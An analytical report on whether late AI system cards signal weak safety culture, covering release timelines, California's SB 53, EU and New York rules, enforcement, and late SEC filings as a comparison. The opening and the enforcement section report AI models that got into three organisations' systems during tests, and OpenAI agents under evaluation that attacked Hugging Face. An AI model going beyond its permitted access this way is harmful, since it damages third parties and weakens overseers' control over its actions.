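On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI described how agents it was evaluating came to attack the Hugging Face platform in July. These incidents either happened after the Institute's cut-off of June 3 or were not public by then, so they did not affect either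 company's grade.

These incidents are ambiguous evidence about safety culture. They happened during tests of dangerous capabilities, so a company that never ran such tests could not have had them. Both companies also disclosed them publicly. xAI has reported nothing similar, which may mean that its tests were better contained, that it ran fewer of them, or that it did not disclose its incidents. But keeping a test away from other people's computers is a basic precaution, and two companies with good records on system cards failed to take it properly.

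Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 between April and the end of July, when it disclosed the incidents. The cards came out promptly, or nearly so, but the public learned of the earliest incident more than three months after it happened. Anthropic may not have discovered it until shortly before the announcement. Even so, the speed at which the company published its cards did not predict how soon the public would learn of a failure.

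Anthropic's treatment of its pause pledge is also a problem for using promptly published system cards as evidence of a strong safety culture. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to continue developing more capable models without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Such a pledge sets out what a company will do when safety and competition conflict, so changing it is more direct evidence about safety culture than the date of a system card.

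One of the Institute's reviewers held that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the panel gave Anthropic's safety framework the best grade of any company's, a B-, because what remained was still the most detailed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. In a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's results, Russell accused companies in general of planning to release systems even when it is "demonstrably unsafe to do so". In Anthropic's defence, it changed the pledge openly and before having to act on it, and a company that expects to break a promise does less harm by withdrawing it than by letting the public rely on it.

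### What happens before release

Documentation lag can't measure anything a developer did before public release, such as training the model, testing it and, often, using it internally. A developer could have put speed ahead of safety at any of those stages and still published the card on launch day.

OpenAI told the Institute that outside testers finished their safety tests of GPT-5.5 only after employees had begun to use the model widely. Meta said that outside tests of Muse Spark were complete before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google did not specify the order. Internal use is risky if a model might attack other systems or interfere with the company's own research, so Meta's procedure was more cautious on this point. OpenAI's card would have had the same date in either order.

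A system card's lateness is counted from the model's public release, so it can't be measured for models that are never released. One of the models involved in Anthropic's incidents was internal and had no release date. As companies use unreleased models more in their own research, this measure will cover a smaller part of what they do.

### Whether lag tells more than that xAI is different

The case for lag as an indicator depends heavily on xAI. Its missing cards in 2025 coincided with weak safeguards on Grok 4, a broken limit on dishonesty, no published safety research and the lowest Index score of the five developers. These findings are consistent with one another, and several don't depend on cards. The correlation between on-time rates and Index scores is 0.36 across all five developers, but without xAI it falls to 0.11, which is practically nothing.

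Even the result for xAI depends on the counting rules. When lateness is counted from first access, Google's best-case on-time rate is lower than xAI's. xAI ranks last only under the lenient rules, which give the other four developers on-time rates of 100 percent. The Index also puts xAI last, but with five developers, two unrelated rankings would have the same company last one time in five.

Lag did have the advantage of being visible sooner than the other evidence, and for xAI it was a correct early warning that anyone could check for free. Grok 4 had no card on July 9, 2025, days before outsiders published their tests of its safeguards and almost a year before the Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F.

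Card publication has tracked changes in developers' Index grades less well. xAI has published a card for every counted release since August 2025, yet its grade fell from a D in the winter edition to an F in the summer edition. Its failure to answer the survey may explain part of the fall.

The same warning would have applied to OpenAI and Google in the spring of 2025, but not to Meta. OpenAI and Google later placed second and third in the Index, ahead of Meta.

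## Whether late cards follow release pace and product strategy

A developer can publish a system card after the model's release because it hasn't finished testing the model, because it has finished testing but hasn't written up the results, or because it is holding back a finished card. These reasons have different implications for safety, even though the delay may be the same.

### Three reasons for a late card

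Unfinished testing is the most worrying reason for a late card, because people are then using a model whose risks the developer hasn't fully measured. If only the write-up is missing, the developer knows the test results, but users and outside experts don't. Withholding a finished card leaves the public just as uninformed, and the developer can't blame the delay on its workload.

Dates inside a card sometimes show why it was late. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. In a passage of its system card quoted by miclchen, the company said that red-teamers had access to versions of the model from early March until late June. Some of the testing therefore took place after launch, though part of that may have concerned features that weren't yet public. OpenAI can't have written the passage before late June, so the card came out more than five weeks after launch unless the company added the passage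 in a revision. OpenAI also wrote in the deep research card that it had kept testing between the Pro and Plus releases.

Google said that it had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro and that the report was on its way. The card's May 9, 2025 update shows that this explanation was less complete than it sounded. Google's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, and sets alert thresholds well below them. If a model stays under a threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before its next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. In the updated card, Google said that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

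Under that rule, Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro based on its predecessor's results and test it for dangerous capabilities later. Google didn't say when it ran those tests. It had told Fortune that it completed two kinds of test before release, but the card lists both separately from the dangerous-capability tests. So Google's statement may have been true even if the tests that matter most for catastrophic misuse were unfinished on March 25.

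Google published the results of those tests between 22 and 45 days after release. The model had reached the alert threshold for assisting cyberattacks, but not the critical level. Google said it would test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

It can be hard to say when a safety evaluation is finished, because a developer may have all its test scores and still not know what they mean. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company settled the question only after further analysis.

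A leak can show that a card was ready before launch. Goldman (2025) reports in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* that the Gemini 3 Pro card leaked on the morning of the model's launch. Holding a card for a few hours so that it appears with the model is harmless. An outsider would need something like a completion date to show that a company had held a card back for weeks, and no such evidence is known for the late cards of 2025. xAI gave neither test dates nor an explanation, so there is no good evidence for any of the three reasons in Grok 4's case.

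### GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same week

Companies differ in many ways besides safety culture, so two releases by the same company make a cleaner comparison, especially if they are close together. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on Monday, April 14, 2025, and o3 on Wednesday, April 16. It never published a card for GPT-4.1, but by Thursday it had published a joint card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The Future of Life Institute measured that card at about 31 pages, 16 of them on the most serious risks. OpenAI's safety culture probably didn't change in those two days, so such a change is unlikely to explain why only one of the releases got a card.

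OpenAI's workload might explain part of the difference. Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework that week, and a team with time for only one card would sensibly have chosen o3's. But a busy week would explain only a delay, and OpenAI has had about 18 months since then to write a card for GPT-4.1. It also had material for one, since it wrote in its May 2025 release notes that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had gone through "standard safety evaluations".

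Release labels don't explain the difference either. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a "research preview", according to VentureBeat, and wrote a system card for it. It didn't write one for GPT-4.1, a finished product it was selling to programmers. OpenAI's own explanation, that it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, fits best.

That is a product decision, but it saved OpenAI little work. A developer can document a weaker model with little effort by relying on tests of a stronger one. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the dangerous-capability results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable. OpenAI likewise referred users of o3-pro to the o3 card in June 2025. It defended GPT-4.1 by saying that models such as o3 outperformed it on many benchmarks, so from April 17 it could have published a page or two that relied on o3's results.

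A short card would also have told outsiders whether GPT-4.1 had crossed the risk limit for release, a question Kahn and Nolan raised. Tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks below that limit, but OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable. The missing card is weak evidence that OpenAI skipped testing GPT-4.1, but stronger evidence that it gave low priority to informing people about models it ranked below its best.

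### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

Google's two flagship releases of 2025 were eight months apart. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 22 days late. Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, and Google DeepMind gives the same date for its card, so the lag for this model, one of the uncertain entries in the release table, is zero. On launch day, The Stack, a technology news site, directed readers to the separate report on dangerous capabilities.

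The preview label can't explain this difference, because both models were previews. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists the model as a "public preview", with a discontinuation date of March 26, 2026. The Stack described the same launch as general availability, which shows how little users could learn from the label. Google had already documented a preview promptly in the spring. It released a second version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, named "05-06" after its date, and the card covered that version by May 9, at most three days later.

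Google had also changed when it tested, and by November its policy was to run dangerous-capability tests on a new frontier model for its first release to outside users. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it ran the full set of tests on what it called "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. It then ran benchmarks and a few further tests on the final version to see whether it had changed enough to require a full rerun. Outside testers also worked on an earlier version.

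Testing an earlier version helps a company have results ready by launch day, but many of those results then describe a slightly different model from the one people use. Google disclosed this and checked the final version, so readers could judge the risk for themselves. It also held back a more powerful mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which according to The Stack was still undergoing safety tests and would follow within weeks. Holding it back for testing avoided the practice Wachter had criticized in April, when companies rushed products to market and looked into safety later.

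Public criticism probably contributed to the change. Best of AI's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), a summary of a TechCrunch article of April 3, reports that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Gemini 2.0 Flash had a card. Fortune published its criticism on April 9. By April 16 both models had cards, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was still in preview. A team clearing a backlog could have produced the same result, so the timing doesn't prove that the articles caused it. By November new legal duties were also arriving, so criticism can't fully explain the punctual card.

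### How long outside testers get

A fast release pace could make cards late by leaving too little time for testing. The best available list of testing times is miclchen's, which was compiled with the help of an AI model and spot-checked, so individual figures may be wrong. The table adds card dates where known.

| Release | Outside tester | Reported testing time | Card public |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 16, 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Within 1 day |
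| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Date not established |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 19, 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Date not established |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Within 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Within 1 day |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | April 23 |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of the gravest risks. None of the tests in the table is known to have lasted that long. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 20 business days before release, but its evaluation took three weeks, or about 15 business days. It is unclear whether METR kept its access until release day.

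Testing has apparently become more hurried at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which draws on a Financial Times report, contrasts six months of testing for GPT-4 with a few days for o3. People involved described the work as less thorough and short of resources. METR had more than a few days with o3, so not every tester was equally short of time. According to the same report, OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

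These dates also give some idea of how long the write-up takes, since OpenAI and Anthropic each went from outside testing to a published card in about two weeks or less. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, finished its work on GPT-5.5 on April 9, and OpenAI reported it in the card two weeks later. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its second version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 26, and Anthropic had published the card by February 6.

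Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published its model card 22 days later. The card was six pages long and left out the dangerous-capability results. If the tests were complete at release, writing the card can hardly explain the whole delay. Google may have a slower approval process than OpenAI or Anthropic. Otherwise, it is likely that some tests were unfinished or that the card had low priority.

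A developer can be short of time and still publish its system card promptly, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo told Anthropic that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and it declined to give a formal assessment. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this in the card. But the card was still missing one outside assessment, which nobody could have inferred from its lag of at most one day.

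A rushed release can lead to a less detailed card rather than a late one. Google published its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro by February 19, 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz complained that Google had run its dangerous-capability tests but gave only a quick summary of them. It is unknown whether pace was the cause. Testing the pace explanation with publication dates alone would miss any loss of detail.

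### Whether lag rises with release pace

GovAI counted 375 releases by four developers over eight years, or about one a month for each developer. Recent releases have come in quicker bursts. OpenAI's release notes list four new or updated models within 16 days in March 2026. Google DeepMind dates its cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to July 21, August 13 and September 2, 2026. At that rate, a card as late as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would appear at about the time the next model replaced the one it described.

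If release pace and product decisions cause late cards, delays should be longer when releases are close together and when the model is minor or a preview. The release table allows a rough check of each prediction.

Crowded release schedules don't explain the late cards well. The table lists nine releases from February to July 2025, or 1.5 a month, and six of them had late or missing cards. From August 2025 to September 2026 it lists 26 releases, or about 1.9 a month, and none had a card known to be late. Adding GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the table omits, raises the earlier rate to 1.8, so known late cards stopped even though the pace stayed roughly the same. The table's missing dates and uneven selection limit this comparison.

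Individual developers don't fit the prediction well either. Anthropic released six of the counted models between April and September 2026, and none is known to have had a late card. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July, and published neither card at launch. The five months between the two releases should have been enough time to document at least one. As a small company, xAI may have had nobody to write the cards, but it decided how many people to employ on safety documents.

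The evidence on minor models is mixed. GPT-4.1 fits the prediction, and so does Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no card in early April 2025. But the other five late or missing cards in the table were for products that ran on their developers' most advanced models. The table consists mostly of leading models, so it can't show how often minor ones lack cards.

Two of the six late or missing cards were for previews, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 3 may be a third, since Google calls it "Grok 3 Beta" in its benchmark table. Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 had no preview or beta label. Google published cards promptly for two previews later in 2025, so the preview label seems to have been a reason Google could give for publishing late rather than something that forced it to.

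Product decisions therefore explain some cases reasonably well, especially GPT-4.1 and the threshold OpenAI set for deep research. Release pace explains much less, and neither pace nor a product label explains why xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card.

### Pace and labels are choices too

A company chooses its release pace, the label it gives a release, and how many people work on the system card. It can also start writing the card earlier or delay the release by a week.

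This makes it risky to compare developers only at times when they were equally busy. Suppose two developers are each late with 10 percent of their cards in quiet months and 50 percent in crowded ones. One makes 2 of its 10 releases in crowded months and the other makes 8. Their expected late rates are 18 and 42 percent overall, but comparing them separately in quiet and crowded months shows no difference. If the second developer crowds its launches because it cares less about safety, that comparison removes the effect the critics wanted to measure.

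Some choices that delay a card don't reflect poor priorities. A team with too few people may postpone the write-up to run more tests, which is probably the right order. A product manager may call a model a preview because its features will change, without thinking about the card. Such a choice is better evidence about safety culture if the people who made it knew the card would be late and could have avoided this without giving up much. For example, Google could have published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on release day by postponing the launch for at most 22 days.

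Developers could resolve much of the dispute by stating when they completed each group of tests and when they decided to release the model. Readers could then tell whether a card was late because testing was unfinished or because the results had not been written up. METR's timeline for GPT-5 already gives such dates for one outside test. Google could have removed most of the doubt about Gemini 2.5 Pro by giving the date of its dangerous-capability tests.

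If a company postponed a launch because the card wasn't ready, that would be stronger evidence, since it would show the company giving something up for documentation. Outsiders rarely learn of such delays. Google's decision to hold back Gemini 3 Deep Think comes close, but Google was waiting for the tests rather than the card.

Staffing records would help distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of interest. If lag fell after a developer hired more people to write cards, without changing its release pace, a staff shortage probably caused the earlier delays. If lag fell soon after public criticism, without new hires, the developer could probably have published on time all along. Google's improvement during 2025 looks more like the second pattern, but its staffing figures aren't public.

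Outside testers could supply some of this evidence on launch day. After the Gemini 3 launch, a reader commenting on Mowshowitz's blog asked why testers couldn't confirm the basic facts at release and publish their full reports later. They could do so in a short signed note giving the version they tested, the dates and whether the work was complete.

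## What changed once the law required a report at release

In 2025, American developers could decide when to publish a system card. Since January 1, 2026, California has required a report by the day a developer releases one of the largest models. If the deadline worked, fewer cards should be late after that date than before. But this comparison is a weak test because there are few releases, other pressures on developers changed at about the same time, and no similar group of developers was exempt from the law.

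### What California requires

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must have a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, with no grace period. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and 30 days to publish a change to their safety framework.

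SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't depend on how the model compares with others, so OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 needed no card because its other models were better would have failed if GPT-4.1 had come out in 2026 and exceeded the threshold. A model below the threshold needs no report, regardless of how many people use it.

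Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. As written, this definition also covers trusted-access programs. A company can't postpone the report by calling a launch "experimental" or limiting it to expensive subscriptions. But the law makes an exception when a developer gives access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could still argue that a small beta was a test.

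Every frontier developer must report its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

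A system card that contains this information counts as the report. Because the law requires only summaries, a card as short as Google's six-page one from April 2025 could probably comply if it included the risk results. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

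Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only large developers can be fined. The fine for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. That maximum is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The law sets no daily fine, so it's unclear how much larger the fine would be for a card 30 days late than for one a day late.

Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can tell which updates require documentation. Developers still write the rule themselves, but the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

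### The rules in Europe and New York

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By the time they place a model with systemic risk on the European market, signatories send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

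A signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late if it promptly supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Google took 22 days to publish its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it would have been one day late even with this extension.

The public doesn't usually see these reports. Signatories publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could therefore meet its European deadline without publishing a card, and outsiders couldn't calculate the lag. xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting duty, while Meta declined to sign the code at all.

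New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | New York's RAISE Act |
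|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2025; fines possible under the AI Act a year later | January 1, 2027 |
| Reader of the report | The public | The AI Office | The public |
| Deadline | At or before deployment | At placement on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | At or before deployment |

### Grok 4.5

The clearest late card of 2026 is xAI's for Grok 4.5. xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, released the model on July 8. According to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026), it was available that day through the company's console, its coding tool Grok Build, and every plan of the coding tool Cursor. The cover of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14, six days after the release.

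July 8 is a better starting point than July 9, the launch date some reports give. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) dates the public launch to July 9 but acknowledges that Cursor users had access a day earlier, and anyone could use Cursor.

Park's article is the only explicit report that Grok 4.5 launched without a card, and it isn't a strong source. The site calls Park a "Forkast mind", which apparently means an AI writer. The article also lists two consumer subscriptions among the ways to get Grok 4.5, but xAI wrote in the card that it would add the model to its consumer apps later. Still, the card's date supports Park's claim that the model launched without one. A review by Osmani, who writes about coding tools, supports it less directly. In a version online by July 11, Osmani praised the model but wrote of its safety and governance, "I'd love to see more published there."

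SB 53 probably applied to Grok 4.5, though xAI hasn't published the total training computation, which would settle the question. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. If 20,000 of them each did 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for that chip, they would reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The model's training data runs to January 2026, which left enough time for this before July. xAI would almost certainly count as a large developer too, because the revenue test includes affiliates and SpaceX earned far more than $500 million in 2025.

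SB 53 doesn't require the report to be called a card, so another document could have met the duty. xAI published benchmark charts at launch, but those wouldn't cover catastrophic risk. No separate transparency report from that week is known, and neither is any explanation from xAI for the delay. The card appeared around mid-July, when xAI was aiming to open the model to European users. That plan may partly explain the card's date, but it wouldn't postpone the Californian deadline. No regulator or court is known to have called the delay a violation, and an outsider can't establish one without the training figure.

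The six days mattered to some extent because the public was using a model that was apparently better at virology than its predecessor, without any published results to show it. xAI reported that Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 percent on a test of expert virology problems. In the card for Grok 4.20, xAI had reported 54 percent for that model and 22 percent for human experts. The two tests may have used different settings, though, and xAI considered the new model's knowledge of dangerous biology to be below its safety threshold.

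The card also needed corrections. In the first version, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 reproduced 80.4 percent of known software vulnerabilities in a hacking test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero because it refused to try. The July 20 revision of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives Opus 4.8 a score of 78.1 percent, taken from tests without safeguards, and shows two other models scoring higher than Grok. The revision seems to have introduced at least one error. It lowers the scores for Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 on a web-search test from about 85 percent to 38.4 and 40.7, the same scores it gives them on an unrelated database test.

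With Grok 4.5 counted as late, xAI's best-case on-time rate falls from four of six releases to three of six. This is below Google's three of five, so xAI now ranks last both when timing starts at first access and under the lenient rules. Resolving this one date also raises the correlation between on-time rates and scores on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index from 0.36 to 0.56, though with five developers it is still far from significant (p = 0.40).

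### Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5

xAI's card for Grok 4.20 has the date April 7, 2026. In it xAI described the model as already publicly available in its consumer apps "as of writing", which suggests that the card came after the release. The release date itself is not established, so the lag could be zero days or several weeks. If xAI first opened the model as a beta, that would normally count as deployment under SB 53.

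xAI doesn't give Grok 4.20's release date anywhere in the card, although that date is one of the seven basic facts SB 53 requires. The card does cover the model's languages, outputs, intended uses and restrictions, and includes risk results and a contact address. xAI may have published the date elsewhere on its website, and as with Grok 4.5 it doesn't say how much computation went into training. The omission isn't proof of a violation, but it's a real gap in a document that may have been meant to satisfy the law, and it prevents anyone from using the card to check whether it was on time.

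No released Gemini 3.5 model is known to lack a card. Google DeepMind lists cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, but its index doesn't show whether the cards were public on release day. It is also unclear whether Meta's card for Muse Spark was late.

### Why the before-and-after comparison is weak

Of the 15 models from 2025 in the release table, six (40 percent) had a late card or none. Of the 20 from 2026, only Grok 4.5 (5 percent) is known to have had a late card. If lateness had nothing to do with the year, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 3 percent by Fisher's exact test, which would normally count as statistically significant.

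The result looks much less impressive with 2025 divided in two:

| Period | Releases | Known late or missing cards |
|---|---|---|
| February to July 2025 | 9 | 6 |
| August to December 2025 | 6 | 0 |
| 2026, under SB 53 | 20 | 1 |

Known late cards had stopped by August 2025, before the governor signed the law. Compared with the second half of 2025, lateness rose slightly after the deadline took effect. But zero late cards in six releases is compatible with an underlying rate of up to 39 percent, so the sample is too small to show that the problem had already gone away. Many of the later cards also lack dates, which adds to the doubt.

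Developers may have changed their habits in anticipation of the law. The bill had been before the legislature since January 2025, and the European duties took effect that August. The criticism of Google, OpenAI and xAI had also come by then and could have led to the same improvement without legislation, so we can't tell from the dates which of these was the cause.

A researcher would normally deal with simultaneous changes by comparing the developers under the law with a group it didn't affect:

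Effect of the law = (late rate after − late rate before, covered group) − (late rate after − late rate before, unaffected group)

If developers covered by the law and developers outside it both improved by 30 percentage points, the law's estimated effect would be zero. But all five developers in the table offer models in California, so none of them can serve as the comparison group. Chinese developers face different regulators at home, so their record wouldn't show what American companies would have done without SB 53. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would make a better comparison group if developers published their training figures, though the same staff may write the cards for large and small models and treat them all alike.

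Some developers also had little to change. Anthropic described much of the framework it published under SB 53 as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". No Anthropic card in the table is known to have been late before or after the law, so the company's record can't show whether the deadline had any effect.

### Enforcement so far

As of December 2026, no fine or lawsuit over a late or missing transparency report is publicly known. The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns a model that had a system card. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said it believed it was complying with the law. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

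The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. That somewhat understates the law, which also requires a report by the time of release, but it fairly describes how much developers can decide for themselves.

The deadline is also the easiest part of SB 53 for outsiders to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a serious weakness for checking whether a developer tested a model properly, but anyone can see whether a report was on the developer's website at launch. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the law covers the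 model, though. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer could verify them.

The state's largest action so far is about a failure during testing. California opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked the Hugging Face platform in July, and it subpoenaed the company at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) added that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

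On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. He blamed the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta shares the critics' view that safety culture is weak, but his evidence is how OpenAI tested its models. The company isn't known to have published any late system cards that year. Bonta's claims remain allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

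The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a role in the case. But the attack came from experimental models that OpenAI was still testing, so the public report required at release couldn't have warned anyone about it. For risks from internal use, SB 53 requires large developers to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months.

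In August, OpenAI urged California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't find the current duties very burdensome, though a large company may also welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

### What a card's timing means under a deadline

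Once the law requires a report, a developer may publish on time because its lawyers insist, not because anyone there cares about informing the public. A punctual system card is therefore weaker evidence about safety culture than it was before, but a late one may be stronger evidence, because the developer missed a deadline it knew about and can no longer say it never promised a date.

Suppose that before the law, developers with a strong safety culture were late with 10 percent of their system cards and developers with a weak one were late with 50 percent. Developers with a weak culture were then five times as likely to be late with a card. If the law cut those rates to 1 and 10 percent, they would be ten times as likely to be late, so a late card would be stronger evidence of a weak culture than before. But a punctual card would be weaker evidence of a strong culture, because developers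 with a strong culture would be only 1.1 times as likely to publish on time (99 percent against 90), down from 1.8 times (90 against 50).

Differences between developers would also be harder to see. A developer that publishes its cards late 50 percent of the time has about a 0.1 percent chance of no late cards in ten releases. One that is late 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance, and its record would then look the same as that of the most careful company in the industry.

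A late card becomes stronger evidence only if the law does more to prevent innocent delays than careless ones. If most of the remaining delays came from honest disputes over whether a model passed 10^26 operations or had changed substantially, the rates of late cards might be 1 percent for the strong group and 2 percent for the weak one. A late card would then be weaker evidence than it was in 2025. Grok 4.5's delay could have come from such a dispute, if xAI thought the model was below the threshold. xAI could show this by publishing the number of operations used in training.

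The fine is small enough that developers still have some choice about complying. A developer that expected to gain more than $1 million by launching a week early could treat the fine as a business cost, so meeting the deadline might still reflect some concern for the rules or for its reputation. Publishing what SB 53 doesn't require is better evidence of safety culture. The law encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices but doesn't require it, so they can decide whether to publish full test results or summaries, and whether to document models below the threshold at all. Google wrote a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which may well be below the threshold.

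## What late reporting predicts in other fields

Five AI developers are too few to show whether late system cards are associated with unsafe conduct. Finance researchers have studied what later happened to thousands of companies that faced the same legal deadlines. Medicine also has thousands of late reports but less evidence about what followed them. The evidence in industrial safety comes mostly from individual accidents.

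### Late company accounts

Companies with shares listed in the United States must file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Until late 2003 the deadlines were 45 days after the end of the quarter and 90 days after the end of the year. The SEC then cut them in stages to 40 and 60 days for the largest companies. A company that misses a deadline must file a notice within a day, explaining why and stating whether it expects to file within a grace period of 5 days for a quarterly report or 15 for an annual one.

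*SEC Filings, Regulatory Deadlines, and Capital Market Consequences* (Bartov and Konchitchki, 2017) studied 2,115 companies that filed late for the first time, for periods ending between 2000 and 2008. Share prices fell by 2.9 percent around the notice of a late quarterly report and by 2.0 percent around the notice of a late annual report, then by about another 13 percent over the next 180 trading days. On average, the companies lost money in the quarter of the notice and in the two quarters after it. Within two years, 16.2 percent had left their stock exchange for reasons other than a merger, compared with 6.9 percent of companies generally.

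The last comparison doesn't adjust for size or financial distress, and many late filers were already doing badly. An exchange can also expel a company for failing to file, so leaving the exchange isn't fully independent of filing late. The share price falls are better evidence. Bartov and Konchitchki measured them against the returns expected given the market, company size, valuation and recent price trends, which adjusts for size fairly well but only partly for distress.

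A late report was apparently a worse sign when it was easy to produce. Investors reacted more strongly to late quarterly reports, which are shorter and unaudited, than to late annual ones. By the same logic, a late six-page system card should cause more concern than a late 200-page one.

The stated reason for the delay also mattered. Companies that blamed accounting problems took the longest, 41 days on average, while those that gave vague reasons took only 11. But in the first 60 trading days after the notice, share prices fell by a further 8.6 percent in the vague group and by only 1.1 percent in the accounting group. Companies that blamed accounting problems alone also had better operating results than the others.

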